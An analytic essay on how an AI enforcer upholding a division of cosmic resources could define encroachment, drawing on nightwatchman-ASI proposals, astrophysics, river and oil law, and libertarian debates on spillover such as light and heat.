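# How to define encroachment when an AI enforces a division of cosmic resources

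## The enforcer and why it needs a definition in advance

Several proposals for the far future would divide the matter, energy and space beyond Earth among parties with different values, and have AI systems keep each party out of what belongs to the others. An *enforcer* is an AI system whose only job is to uphold the agreed division. A party's *share* is what the division assigns to it, and the party is the share's *holder*. *Encroachment* is an act or effect that the division forbids because it reaches into another holder's share without consent. No such division exists yet. The proposals describe the enforcer's powers in some detail but include very little about how it would recognise encroachment, which is hard even in simple cases.

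Suppose an agreement gives the Milky Way to one holder and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, to another. Much later, three things reach Andromeda. A probe from the Milky Way has drifted off course and is mining an asteroid for material to repair itself and perhaps to build a second probe. A faint infrared glow arrives from billions of stars that the Milky Way's holder has surrounded with machinery. A radio signal arrives carrying a computer program and instructions for running it. Andromeda's holder complains about all three. The Milky Way's holder, if the enforcer could ask, might answer that the probe is a malfunction and the asteroid worthless, that everything warm gives off heat, and that the program does nothing to people who don't run it. The enforcer in Andromeda has to decide whether any of this violates the division, and the rule "each party keeps to its own galaxy" doesn't settle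 the question.

The machinery around the stars in the example is a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and catch most of its light. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a swarm would collect roughly two billion times as much sunlight as Earth does. Whatever work a machine does with that energy, it must eventually radiate the energy as *waste heat*. A complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would glow in the infrared at a little over 100°C and radiate about as much total power as the bare star did, less anything its owner stored or beamed elsewhere.

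A *self-replicating probe* is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. After 37 doublings, one probe becomes more than a hundred billion, about as many as the lower estimates of the number of stars in the Milky Way. So a single stray probe on a worthless asteroid might matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what it does next.

### Three proposals for an enforcer

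Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes that a leading country or coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI far more capable than any human) solely to keep world peace. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from violence and theft and does almost nothing else. Neyman's watchman would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that could overpower it, but would leave one-off murders to the police.

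On space, the watchman's main duty would be to block premature claims. Neyman compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 that gives the other great powers all of Canada and England the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today should honour that treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later people and had no idea what they were giving up. So if Singapore, say, bought a large part of the reachable universe tomorrow and launched probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes.

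That makes encroachment easy to recognise while the ban lasts, since any launch to claim territory counts. It becomes harder to recognise once the ban ends, and Neyman admits to having no detailed account of how parts of space would open up over time. A commenter on the post added that if the powers on Earth fail to agree on something new, they can fall back on present property rights plus a ban on war, but that a similar fallback is hard to specify for resources nobody has claimed.

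The second proposal does assume that people own parts of space. It comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space governance covers how cosmic resources would be divided afterwards. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique of the scenario, people could trade their claims on these resources, and the supplement suggests possibly distributing 10% now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on.

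The supplement mentions enforcement only in passing. It suggests, as one option, putting a nightwatchman ASI aboard every probe bound for another star system, so that the new colony cannot launch probes to "seize space resources that belong to others". The passage covers encroachment by probe but not by heat, light or signals, and a machine could not apply it without definitions of "seize" and "belong".

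Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes that passage and builds a whole scheme on it. Forethought, a research organisation, wants the enforcer in every inhabited star system to prevent three kinds of disaster:

- a race to grab resources, in which the racers burn up much of what they are racing for;
- acts that could wreck everyone's share at once, such as catastrophic physics experiments;
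- the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The scheme is specific about machinery. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage over the colony it travels with, watch the build-up of industry, audit how the colony uses its computers, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It could also enforce contracts between distant parties, and perhaps collect taxes. Yet the rule about shares comes down to a phrase, "respecting property rights". (The ban on mass suffering is a different sort of rule. It applies to what a holder does inside its own share, so it isn't about encroachment at all.)

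Forethought acknowledges the drafting problem in general terms. A code that is too expansive and too hard to update may shut off moral and social progress, but if it is too minimal, rogue actors will find a way around its letter. Forethought also says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. That condition seems right, and it makes the missing definition more serious than it looks, because nobody can verify that a machine enforces only the rule against encroachment until somebody has written the rule down.

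In August 2022, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, came closer to a formula when he described a "night watchman Singleton", a single dominant AI that guarantees a baseline of security and does nothing more. *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare bones morality* collects the relevant statements. Each citizen gets a score of zero if nobody has violated their boundaries, and a negative score otherwise. A shortfall in basic access to natural resources also lowers the score. The AI then maximises the *minimum* score over all citizens, so small benefits for many people cannot justify a grave violation of one person.

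A machine could at least compute this if somebody had already told it where the boundaries are. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* puts locating them ahead of protecting them, and for a galaxy, locating them takes most of the effort. The minimum is also a poor measure over long distances. If one citizen somewhere is at −10, pushing another from −1 to −9 doesn't change the minimum, so the formula registers no loss. An enforcer in Andromeda also can't know the minimum, because the worst-off citizen may live in a galaxy whose news won't arrive for millions of years.

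### Why punishment comes too late

Light takes about 2.5 million years to travel between Andromeda and the Milky Way, and nothing travels faster. Suppose an aggressor in Andromeda starts seizing unsettled stars there that belong to someone in the Milky Way. At a tenth of the speed of light, its probes cover 100,000 light-years, a good part of the way across Andromeda, in a million years. News of the first seizure reaches the Milky Way 1.5 million years after that, and any fleet sent in response needs at least another 2.5 million years to get there. By then, the aggressor has held the stars for about four million years.

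Human precedent is little reassurance, because past empires governed across much shorter delays. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that before mounted couriers, authority travelled no faster than a messenger on foot. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century, but the delay to Andromeda is ten million times longer.

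The threat of punishment might still work. A holder that expects to live for billions of years, and cares about the distant future as much as the present, might well fear a penalty five million years off. But somebody has to be willing to deliver it, and Forethought expects the neighbouring galaxies to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences. If defence in space is easier than attack, which is the case Forethought mostly considers, an aggressor that has had four million years to fortify itself may be too well defended for anyone to punish. Trade has the same weakness. In Forethought's example, someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda agree to make sacrifices for each other, and the one in Andromeda cheats. The honest partner keeps making sacrifices for 2 million years (Forethought rounds the distance down) before finding out.

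So the enforcer has to be local and act before the damage is done. For probes, this means the nightwatchman sits in the colony they depart from and prevents the launch. It sees the launch, heading and cargo but never the arrival, whereas an enforcer at the destination sees the arrival and can only guess at what the sender intended. A good definition should lead both to the same verdict, since they may well be judging the same act and cannot confer.

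The destination gets some notice if someone at the point of departure sends a warning at launch. A probe that travels from the Milky Way to Andromeda at 99% of the speed of light arrives about 25,000 years after the warning. At 99.99%, the gap shrinks to about 250 years. Either might be long enough to prepare a defence, but both are far too short to send a question back and get an answer.

### Whether a rule could last that long

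An enforcer can apply a rule for millions of years only if the rule survives that long. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that this is technically feasible once artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning here AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) exists. If an institution keeps many digital copies of the rule and restores damaged ones from the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Error-free computation is also feasible, since the redundancy it requires increases a calculation of *w* steps to on the order of *w* log *w* steps.

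An institution could also store whole minds, rather than a text, that have spent a long time learning what a rule is for and how its founders would want it applied in odd cases. When a new case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of one of them, unaffected by anything that had happened since it was stored, and ask it how the rule applies.

The claim assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem, at least for AI of about human level, so that the system really pursues the goal its makers intended. It also assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and does not run into a powerful alien civilisation. Given AGI, *AGI and Lock-in* is especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, where a society could stop changing. It is less confident about trillions of years, but still considers stability for that long more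 likely than not to be possible, aliens aside. The weakest part of the argument is that an AI that keeps learning might slowly come to understand its goal differently, and the argument does not rule out every way this could happen.

If all of this holds, the enforcer will perfectly preserve whatever the drafters wrote, including their mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as a fairly minor problem, since a system that bans weapons of mass destruction can get some borderline cases wrong so long as it stops every flagrant one. Mistakes about encroachment matter more, because a holder can study and exploit a borderline that stays in the same place for a million years. Two of the suggested safeguards also fit the problem poorly. One is a central interpreter whose rulings everyone follows, which the speed of light makes impossible between galaxies. The other is to fall back, in a hopeless dilemma,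 on an option that is suboptimal but clearly not catastrophic. When two holders dispute the same asteroid, however, even doing nothing favours whoever is mining it.

Forethought would let legitimate authorities send later corrections to every nightwatchman. These can help, but they take as long to arrive as any other message, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant settlements out of contact, leaving them permanently with the last version they received.

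On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested an easier way to find mistakes early. People would first expand within the solar system, multiplying their resources by ten at a time and looking at what went wrong before the next step. After about seven steps, each person would have their portion of a Dyson swarm around the Sun. This is a good suggestion, because disputes over stray machines, heat and signals would presumably all come up at that scale. But messages there take only hours, so the trial couldn't show how an enforcer would act with nobody to consult.

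A more basic objection is that no division would survive superintelligence. Property rights hold because some power enforces them, and a superintelligence that wanted the galaxies for itself would have little reason to respect them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* notes this view but sets it aside to argue about the world of Plan A on its own terms, while placing that world at around the 95th to 99th percentile of how well its author expects things to go. The objection may be correct as a forecast, but the question of how to define encroachment only arises if an enforcer is able and willing to uphold a division, and in that case the objection does not apply. The holders need not be human, since several AIs that split the galaxies among themselves and wanted to avoid fighting over them would need much the same definition.

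### Five requirements

The distances, the delays and the enforcer's own power put five demands on any definition of encroachment.

Encroachment must be *observable locally*, meaning that the enforcer can reach a verdict from what it can measure where it is, at the time. A rule that depends on the sender's motives, or on the total effect across all shares, fails this test. A rule that depends on who currently owns a star also fails if the owner sold it last year to someone in another galaxy.

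The rule must also *trigger in time*, which for some acts means before anything has crossed into anyone's share. On Earth this is often manageable, because an army massing at a border is easy to recognise. In Neyman's example, the watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland, warns it that the invasion will fail, and destroys the weapons only if the warning doesn't work. A probe under construction is harder to judge, because it could be bound for the holder's own stars or for someone else's. Forethought concedes that nobody yet knows the minimum capability at which a probe becomes dangerous. It considers slow probes that cannot copy themselves harmless and places the threshold somewhere above that. A rule that triggers earlier relies more on prediction and will stop more innocent launches.

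The third demand is that the definition be *neutral between values*. The holders accepted a division because they disagree about what is worth doing with a galaxy. One may want to fill it with the simplest possible pleasure, another with copies of particular people, and a third may want it left dark and empty. If the enforcer has to judge how much a loss matters and uses a scale based on one holder's values, it in effect gives that holder part of everyone else's share. Complete neutrality may be impossible, since even "damage" suggests a view about what a share is for, but some definitions are more neutral than others.

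The definition also has to be *robust to new technology*, because a list of forbidden devices would be out of date long before the first probe reached Andromeda. Forethought proposes delaying expansion until science is nearly complete, when the drafters would know what they are guarding against. That would help a good deal if everyone agreed to wait. *AGI and Lock-in* raises a related problem: a goal has to be stated in terms of other concepts, and it is unclear what happens to the goal if those concepts change. A rule about "matter" or "entering" assumes a particular theory of physics, which the enforcer may later replace with a better one.

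Finally, the definition must be *rarely wrong*. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems, so each enforcer's chance of ever failing would have to be far smaller than one in 10¹⁵. That standard makes sense for errors that let a colony destroy its neighbours but would be far too strict for a dispute over one asteroid, and Forethought accepts looser enforcement where the stakes are lower. False alarms are errors too, because an enforcer with overwhelming force can cripple an innocent holder, and no other galaxy could step in for millions of years.

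Backups and error correction reduce the faults of individual machines. Forethought also considers giving the nightwatchmen very different designs, so that one bug could not disable them all. None of these measures would fix a mistake in the definition, because every enforcer would apply the same definition.

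## Describing each share so that it survives motion and change in value

An enforcer cannot tell whether someone has encroached on a share until it knows what the share contains, and existing proposals describe shares loosely and in different ways. Much of the discussion is about whole galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies*, a sceptical essay, mocks the worry that most people will end up "owning mere continents or major planets". *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* would hand out space in shells, the first 1,000 light-years now and each further 1,000 later. The 10% instalments in the *AI 2040* supplement are fractions of a total that could be measured in stars, kilograms or value.

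A share could be a region of space, a list of named bodies, a quantity of mass or energy, or a fraction of total value. Even for simple acts, whether a neighbour has taken anything from the holder's share depends on which description is used. The table lists four such acts.

| What the neighbour does | Region | Named bodies | Quantity of mass | Fraction of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tows away a star and leaves an identical one | Yes | Yes | No | No |
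| Fuses all of a star's hydrogen and leaves the helium | Yes | Doubtful | Barely, since over 99% of the mass remains | Yes |
| Waits until a star drifts over the border, then dismantles it | No | Yes | Yes, if the star still counts toward the holder's total | Yes, on the same condition |
| Stays at home and invents a better reactor | No | No | No | Yes |

### A border that stars drift across

A share described as a region is the easiest to check, because the enforcer only has to know where things are. The description also covers everything inside the border, including dust, gas and undiscovered objects. Anyone who enters the region and removes something has taken from the share.

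Describing a share is difficult because its contents move. A star near the Sun ordinarily moves at about 20 km/s relative to its neighbours. At that speed, about one fifteen-thousandth the speed of light, it covers about 67 light-years in a million years, while neighbouring stars in this part of the galaxy are only about five light-years apart.

Suppose two holders divide the area with a flat border 1,000 light-years square. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year here, so at that speed a star crosses the border in each direction roughly every 15 years, or about 67,000 each way in a million years. Although the numbers balance, a holder could lose a star just after finishing a Dyson swarm around it. Each holder would also have a reason to dismantle its stars before they crossed, which would lead to the race to use up resources that the enforcer is supposed to prevent.

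It isn't clear what a "fixed" border should be fixed to. The Sun circles the centre of the Milky Way at about 230 km/s, or nearly 770 light-years in a million years, so a border at rest relative to the centre would soon enclose entirely different stars. A border that turns with the Sun would keep the same stars for longer, but stars closer to the centre complete their orbits sooner and would gradually move ahead of it.

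Regions work better on the very largest scale. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a study of how much of the universe anyone could ever reach, explains the coordinates that cosmologists use at that scale. They divide every distance by the amount space has stretched, which gives a *comoving* distance. On a comoving grid, far-apart galaxies stay roughly where they are while the universe expands, so a border drawn on the grid keeps nearly the same galaxies on each side. But gravity holds small groups of galaxies together, so they don't expand with the grid, and a comoving border doesn't help to divide the 55 galaxies in the Milky Way's own group.

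Countries that use rivers as borders have long had a similar problem. Under a rule that goes back to Roman law, the border moves with the river if the river shifts gradually, wearing away one bank and building up the other, but stays in the old bed if the river suddenly breaks through into a new one. The United States and Mexico wrote this rule into a convention in 1884, but it did not settle their dispute over the Chamizal, about 600 acres of formerly Mexican land that the Rio Grande had left on the American side at El Paso. Part of the shift came from floods in the 1860s that tore away the bank quickly, without the river jumping to a new bed. In 1911, an arbitration commission decided that this was not gradual and split the tract along the river's 1864 course. The American government rejected the award, partly because nobody could say where that course had been. The two countries settled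 only in 1963, and then built a concrete channel to hold the river in place.

An enforcer couldn't wait a century for people to settle whether a shift was "gradual" or where something used to be, so a drafter should prefer numbers to adjectives and attach a dated map. Because nearly all stellar drift is gradual, the rule would also require the border to bend around each drifting star to keep it on its holder's side. After a few million years the border would be so tangled that it would be simpler to list which stars belong to whom.

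### Bodies that scatter, merge and dissolve

If each share is a list of named bodies, a star remains its holder's wherever it goes, and taking means removing, using up or destroying something on the list. This solves the drift problem and also covers stars that leave their galaxy. From Earth's position, anything faster than about 0.2% of the speed of light escapes the Milky Way, and a close pass by the black hole at the centre can throw a star out faster than that. Ord notes that over extremely long times, chance encounters will also throw out many of the smaller stars.

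The list needs a rule about access. If an ejected star passes through another holder's territory, its owner must enter that territory to use it. A drafter can grant a right of passage or say that the owner loses the star. Without either rule, no one can use the star while it is there, because its owner may not enter the territory and no one else may touch the star.

Mergers are harder to handle, because a division that gives the Milky Way to one holder and Andromeda to another assumes that there will always be two galaxies. According to Ord, in 150 billion years there will be only one, surrounded by a tightening cloud of dwarf galaxies that will also have merged into it by about 450 billion years. Astronomers are unsure whether the two big galaxies will merge within the next 10 billion years or later. Few stars will collide, because they are so small compared with the gaps between them. A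 share defined as a list of individual stars would therefore survive the merger, but a share defined only as "Andromeda" would not. Gas clouds will collide and mix, though, and form new stars with material from both galaxies. The two central black holes, one of about 4 million solar masses and the other of at least 100 million, will probably merge too, and nobody will be able to separate them again.

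Even an undisturbed star changes after it is listed. The Sun will shed nearly half its mass as gas before it ends as a white dwarf, and that gas may eventually become part of a star in somebody else's share. A list of only stars and planets also leaves out most matter. By Ord's account, dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98% of all matter. Neither is much use today, but if somebody learned to use the plasma, the list would leave nearly all of it to whoever reached it first.

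### Gas and the law of oil

Defining a share as a quantity of mass or energy seems to suit such material better. The holder has a right to a certain number of kilograms, and taking from it means leaving it with fewer. This still works when material mixes, since a holder can have a right to 4% of a merged black hole without anyone knowing which 4%. But a total doesn't identify particular objects, so two holders who are both short of their totals can claim the same asteroid, and the enforcer has no ground for choosing between them.

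American oil law faced this problem. In the late 19th century, courts compared oil and gas to wild animals, which belong to whoever catches them. Under this *rule of capture*, landowners who drilled on their own land kept whatever came up, even if it had flowed there from under the farm next door. A neighbour who objected could drill too. Owners lined their boundaries with wells and pumped as fast as they could, which lowered the underground pressure so quickly that a lot of oil could not be recovered.

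States later limited how closely owners could space wells and how much they could pump. Many also allowed a majority of owners to force the rest into a single unit covering the whole field. The owners of a unit divide its output by an agreed formula, no matter whose land the wells are on, so nobody gains by draining a neighbour's land.

If a cloud of gas straddles two shares, their owners have the same incentive to race to collect it, using magnetic scoops instead of wells. Pooling the gas would remove that incentive, but an oil unit relies on an operator who reads every meter. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and the cloud might be gone by the time a report of overcollection crossed it. A fixed quota for each collector, in kilograms per million years, would be cruder than pooling, but the enforcer beside the collector could apply it without consulting anyone.

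Oil owners mostly fought over the formula for dividing the oil. Surface area is easy to measure, but the rock under one farm may hold ten times as much oil as the rock under the next. Estimates of recoverable oil are fairer, but each owner's engineers produce a different one. Describing an entire share involves the same choice between what is easy to measure and what people care about.

### What a kilogram is worth

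Any mass *m* is equivalent to an energy *E* = *mc*², but machines differ greatly in how much of that energy they can extract. Over its life, the Sun will turn only about 0.07% of its mass into energy, because it fuses little beyond the hydrogen in its core. A machine that fused all of its hydrogen fuel into helium would convert about 0.7% of that fuel's mass into energy.

Black holes can release much more energy from the same matter. Matter that spirals into one through a disk heats up and radiates before it falls in. Ord gives a yield of 5.7% of the matter's mass-energy, which is the theoretical figure for a hole that doesn't spin, 1 − √(8/9). For a hole that spins as fast as physics allows, it is 1 − 1/√3, or about 42%. Real holes would probably spin a little more slowly and yield less. Still, a kilogram might be worth about 600 times as much to its holder with the best technology as with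 ordinary sunlight.

This matters because shares may differ in what they contain. Suppose one holder accepts many stars and another accepts a few fast-spinning black holes with some gas nearby. While both live on starlight, the second holder's share is worth far less. Once they learn to produce energy by feeding matter to black holes, the second holder has the better energy source, while the first has fuel but no comparable way to use it. Ord remarks that if anyone could extract usable energy from dark energy, the unknown energy that fills all of space, it would dwarf every other source, since its total grows without bound as space expands. The share with the most empty space would then be the most valuable.

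The value of a share of energy also depends on when it is used, because the least energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. By Ord's figures, the background will be a trillionth as warm as now in about 500 billion years, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. Ord treats this gain only as an upper bound, because hardware may not work at such low temperatures, and notes that other researchers doubt whether waiting would help as much as it seems. The cooling also makes a neighbour's stray heat more harmful.

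### Value in the bargain, kilograms in the rule

The case for tying shares to value is that the holders thought they were dividing value. A division in kilograms could repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake of the signatories to the imaginary treaty of 1700 in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* measures holdings by *negentropy*, roughly the capacity to do useful work, because computing power and years of life ultimately depend on it. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much negentropy as one. If shares are meant to provide years of life, a rule that counts kilograms protects the wrong thing.

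A value index would be a bad definition of encroachment. Suppose two holders each have a share worth 50 units, and one invents a better reactor that triples the value of its share to 150. The other's share is still worth 50 units, but its fraction of the total has fallen from a half to a quarter because of something another party did without its consent. An enforcer that protected fractions would therefore have to treat the invention as encroachment. It would also have to know what everyone else's share was worth, which no enforcer can observe locally.

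Any common scale of value would favour some holders over others, so the index would also fail the neutrality requirement. For instance, a holder that wants its stars left dark would regard an efficient power station as damage.

The holders could also game the index. If it relied on their own reports, each would claim to have less than it did. If it relied on market prices, a holder could arrange sales with a partner at whatever price suited them both. If it relied on energy output, a holder could hide its best machines, or wreck part of its own share and ask the others to restore its fraction. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* raises a similar objection to a plan that reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. It calls such schemes unusually easy to "Goodhart", which means to satisfy a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. Mass is much harder to fake, because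 the enforcer can weigh a star by watching what orbits it.

It is better to use value only while the parties are bargaining over who gets what, and then to record the result in physical terms. Giving every share a similar mix of stars, gas, black holes and empty space reduces the risk that new technology will later change which shares are worth more, because it would raise the value of all the shares together. Very large shares should have similar mixes almost automatically, since cosmologists start to treat the universe as roughly uniform above a radius of about 300 million light-years, according to Ord. A share of one galaxy lacks this protection, so its holder has to accept the risk that its relative value will change.

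No single physical description covers everything, but several can be combined. Stars and black holes can go on a dated list, and their holders keep them wherever they drift. The surrounding space can belong to the holder of the nearest listed star, so each region moves with its star and covers uncatalogued asteroids. Loose gas can be divided by quota. Under this scheme, the probe that mines an asteroid in Andromeda is taking from the holder of the nearest star, even though the asteroid is on no list and worth almost nothing. The drawback is a map full of enclaves, because stars with different holders will drift among each other. An enforcer could track these enclaves more easily than a human land registry could.

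### Galaxies that slip out of reach

A share can also become unusable even if nothing in it changes. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit. Ord calculates that an average of three of them pass beyond it each year, or about one part in 5 billion.

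A million years of delay puts 0.02% of the galaxies reachable today out of reach, 100 million years puts 2% out of reach, and a billion years about 20%. If the waits in *AI 2040*'s supplement kept growing tenfold, the tenth and last instalment would fall due in 10 billion years, when about 80% would be beyond the reach of anyone who had waited on Earth. A share of "ten percent" would therefore need a clause specifying whether it meant 10% of today's total or of what was left.

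The losses are also uneven. Suppose one holder gets the nearer half of the reachable galaxies and another gets the farther half, which begins about 13 billion light-years out. If both wait a billion years before leaving Earth, the second loses 40% of its galaxies and the first loses none. Speed matters even more, since travellers limited to a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can. Equal lists of galaxies may therefore give holders very unequal amounts of reachable matter, so the drafters should allow for distance and speed while they are still bargaining.

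All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, and a constant density means *w* = −1. In 2025, however, a large galaxy survey called DESI published distances that, combined with data from supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, favoured a *w* that changes over time. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports that recalibrating one catalogue lowered the highest figure from 4.2 to 3.2. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) then merged two catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a preference of 3.3 standard deviations, though a Bayesian comparison of the two models favoured a changing *w* only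 weakly.

Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, is more sceptical and sees no compelling case yet that dark energy is changing. With the merged catalogue and the DESI distances alone, the preference for changing dark energy is only 1.6 standard deviations, and errors of about 0.01 magnitude in matching the brightness of near and far supernovae could matter. Efstathiou's reading seems safer for now, but a rule meant to last a million years shouldn't depend on it.

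Ord explains that if *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies is ever reachable. The best fit of Camilleri and colleagues puts *w* at about −0.86 today and rising. If their formula held into the future, *w* would pass −1/3 before the universe reached twice its present scale, and the acceleration would stop, but the data don't justify extending the formula that far. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) mentions an even more remote possibility, that the expansion reverses and everything collapses. In either case, galaxies that had seemed lost for good might come back within reach, and it would matter who owned them. So the division should not cancel a holder's title to a galaxy merely because today's cosmology puts it out of reach.

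If the standard model is right, on the other hand, nobody will be able to travel between groups of galaxies after about 150 billion years, so encroachment between groups will be impossible. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off around then. They could do so only where each group had a single holder, because neighbours inside a group could still reach each other.

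### Nature, the holder or somebody else

A loss can be encroachment only if another party causes it by doing something the division forbids. When a galaxy passes out of reach, a star explodes, or gas drifts away on its own, the holder loses something, but no one has taken it. If the division insured holders against such losses, the enforcer would have to compensate them by seizing resources from innocent holders. Losses that a holder brings on itself don't count either, such as when it burns its hydrogen wastefully, sells a star, or waits 100 million years before launching anything.

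The same physical loss can have different causes. If a holder chooses to wait 100 million years before launching, it loses 2% of the galaxies it could have reached and is itself responsible for the loss. If a neighbour blockades its launches for the same period, the holder loses the same galaxies, but the neighbour is responsible even though it never touched them. To distinguish these cases, the enforcer needs a baseline, such as what would have happened without the neighbour's act.

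River law already separates causes in this way. In 1906, an American irrigation company dug a cut that moved the Rio Grande and left about 400 acres of Texas on the Mexican side. The border did not move with the water, because the company, not the river, had made the change. Oil law makes a similar distinction. In 1948, the Supreme Court of Texas considered a well that had blown out and drained gas from under a neighbour's land. The court held that the rule of capture, which would have protected the drillers if they had produced and sold the gas, did not protect them if they had wasted it through negligence.

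In space, the hard cases will be deliberate acts that look natural. A huge mirror on one side of a star would make the star's own light push it. The push would change the speed of a star like the Sun by only about 10 metres per second in a million years, but after 100 million years, ignoring the galaxy's gravity, the star would be some 170 light-years from where it would otherwise have been. A holder could use this to steer a star close to a neighbour's planets and disturb their orbits. An enforcer that saw only the last thousand years of the approach, after the mirror was gone, would see an ordinary drifting star. The dated list should therefore record each star's velocity as well as its position, so that an enforcer can work out where the star ought to be.

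## Choosing the test: any crossing, actual harm or a fixed limit

Besides a record of who owns what, an enforcer needs a rule for what holders may do to each other's shares. Stealing a star is clearly encroachment, but most complaints will probably be about *spillover*, meaning any effect of one holder's activity that reaches another's share, such as light, heat, dust or a stray machine. Nobody can avoid all spillover, so the drafters need a test for when it counts as encroachment and when a holder must tolerate it.

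Under a *crossing test*, anything that enters another's share without consent is encroachment. Under a *harm test*, a crossing counts only if it interferes with the holder's use of the share. Under a *limit test*, a crossing counts only if it exceeds a fixed physical quantity, such as a set number of watts per square metre.

### A neighbour's lamp

Suppose your neighbour has a lamp 100 metres from your house that gives off one watt of visible light in all directions. It emits nearly three billion billion photons a second, and about 20 trillion of them land on each square metre of your wall. Together they deliver 8 millionths of a watt, roughly as much light as the ground gets from the sky on a clear, moonless night.

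Under the crossing test, your neighbour encroaches on your land whenever the lamp is on. Under the harm test, it depends on how the light affects you. It does nothing to someone asleep behind curtains, but it may spoil the view of an astronomer with a telescope in the garden. Under a limit test set at, say, a thousandth of a watt per square metre, the lamp uses less than 1% of the allowance, so your neighbour could light a hundred more without encroaching.

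The lamp is a common example in libertarian political philosophy, where people have argued for decades about what an owner may forbid. They were thinking of houses and factories, but a drafter faces the same choices.

### Permission for every photon

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman imagines firing a thousand-megawatt laser at someone's front door. If I do this to you, I plainly violate your property rights. If your right over your land is absolute, I still need your permission when I dim the beam to the strength of a flashlight. The same then applies to every lamp and match. Anyone who can see my light, even through a telescope, is receiving my photons on their property and can forbid me to turn it on. I also need my neighbours' permission to breathe out, because the carbon dioxide I exhale reaches their land.

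Friedman asks who would decide which crossings are significant if only those counted. If the owner decides, nothing has changed. If somebody else does, the right is no longer absolute and people are judging rules by their consequences. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib (2014), takes the laser and the lamp as evidence that property needs conventions. The two differ physically only in the number and energy of their photons, and natural law alone can't plausibly fix the amount at which light becomes a violation.

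Over cosmic distances, a strict crossing test is even less workable. Nearly 500 trillion infrared photons from a single Dyson swarm in the Milky Way would hit every Earth-sized planet in Andromeda each second, so the test would forbid practically all industry. It would also be unclear whether to count photons or energy. For the same total power, a swarm emits about 15 times as many photons as the bare star, because each infrared photon carries less energy. Building a swarm would therefore greatly increase the crossing measured in photons, but leave it almost unchanged measured in energy.

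The economist Robert Murphy defends strict rights in FEE's *Nanoaggressions* (2015). He discusses a real lawsuit in which Arthur Firstenberg sued a neighbour for more than $1 million over radiation from devices including a WiFi router and dimmer switches. Murphy imagines a judge who grants all of Firstenberg's demands. The neighbour could then countersue, because Firstenberg's own photons reach her house too. People who could all block each other's activities would soon reach an agreement, much as buyers in a new housing development accept its rules about loud music.

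This is a good answer for the founders of a cosmic division, who all take part in the negotiation and can consent in advance to some of each other's light. But they would have to say how much, which amounts to adopting the fixed-limit test.

The crossing test works much better for solid objects. A holder can't avoid giving off heat, but it can live a full life without sending machines into a neighbour's galaxy. The enforcer only has to establish that an object came in and where it came from, not what the asteroid was worth. The rule needs an exception for natural dust and rocks, which will always drift across, but a manufactured probe is easy to tell apart from them.

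### Interference according to whom?

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard offers an answer to the photon problem, using radio waves as his example. He argues that a car on your lawn is an invasion even if it doesn't damage the grass, because you can't use the space it takes up. Radio waves also cross your land, but you can't sense them and they do you no harm. Rothbard therefore counts as invasions only "boundary crossings that in some way interfere with the owner's use or enjoyment". He would require anyone who complains of an imperceptible crossing to prove, beyond a reasonable doubt, both the harm and who caused it. If radio waves were found to cause cancer, he thinks courts should stop them.

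Rothbard does not count harm alone as an invasion of property. Someone who starts selling a better razor blade may ruin a rival, but nothing has invaded the rival's property, and owning property does not include owning its value. The same applies to someone who invents a better reactor and so shrinks everyone else's fraction of the total value. A sensible harm test therefore requires that something cross a boundary and that the crossing interfere with use.

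One weakness of Rothbard's test is that it depends on the senses. He treats visible and tangible invasions as illegal in themselves, and imperceptible ones as innocent until someone proves harm. Light from a lamp is visible, so it is harder to place in the second group than radio waves are. The holder of a galaxy would also presumably have instruments that could detect almost anything, so hardly any crossing would be imperceptible.

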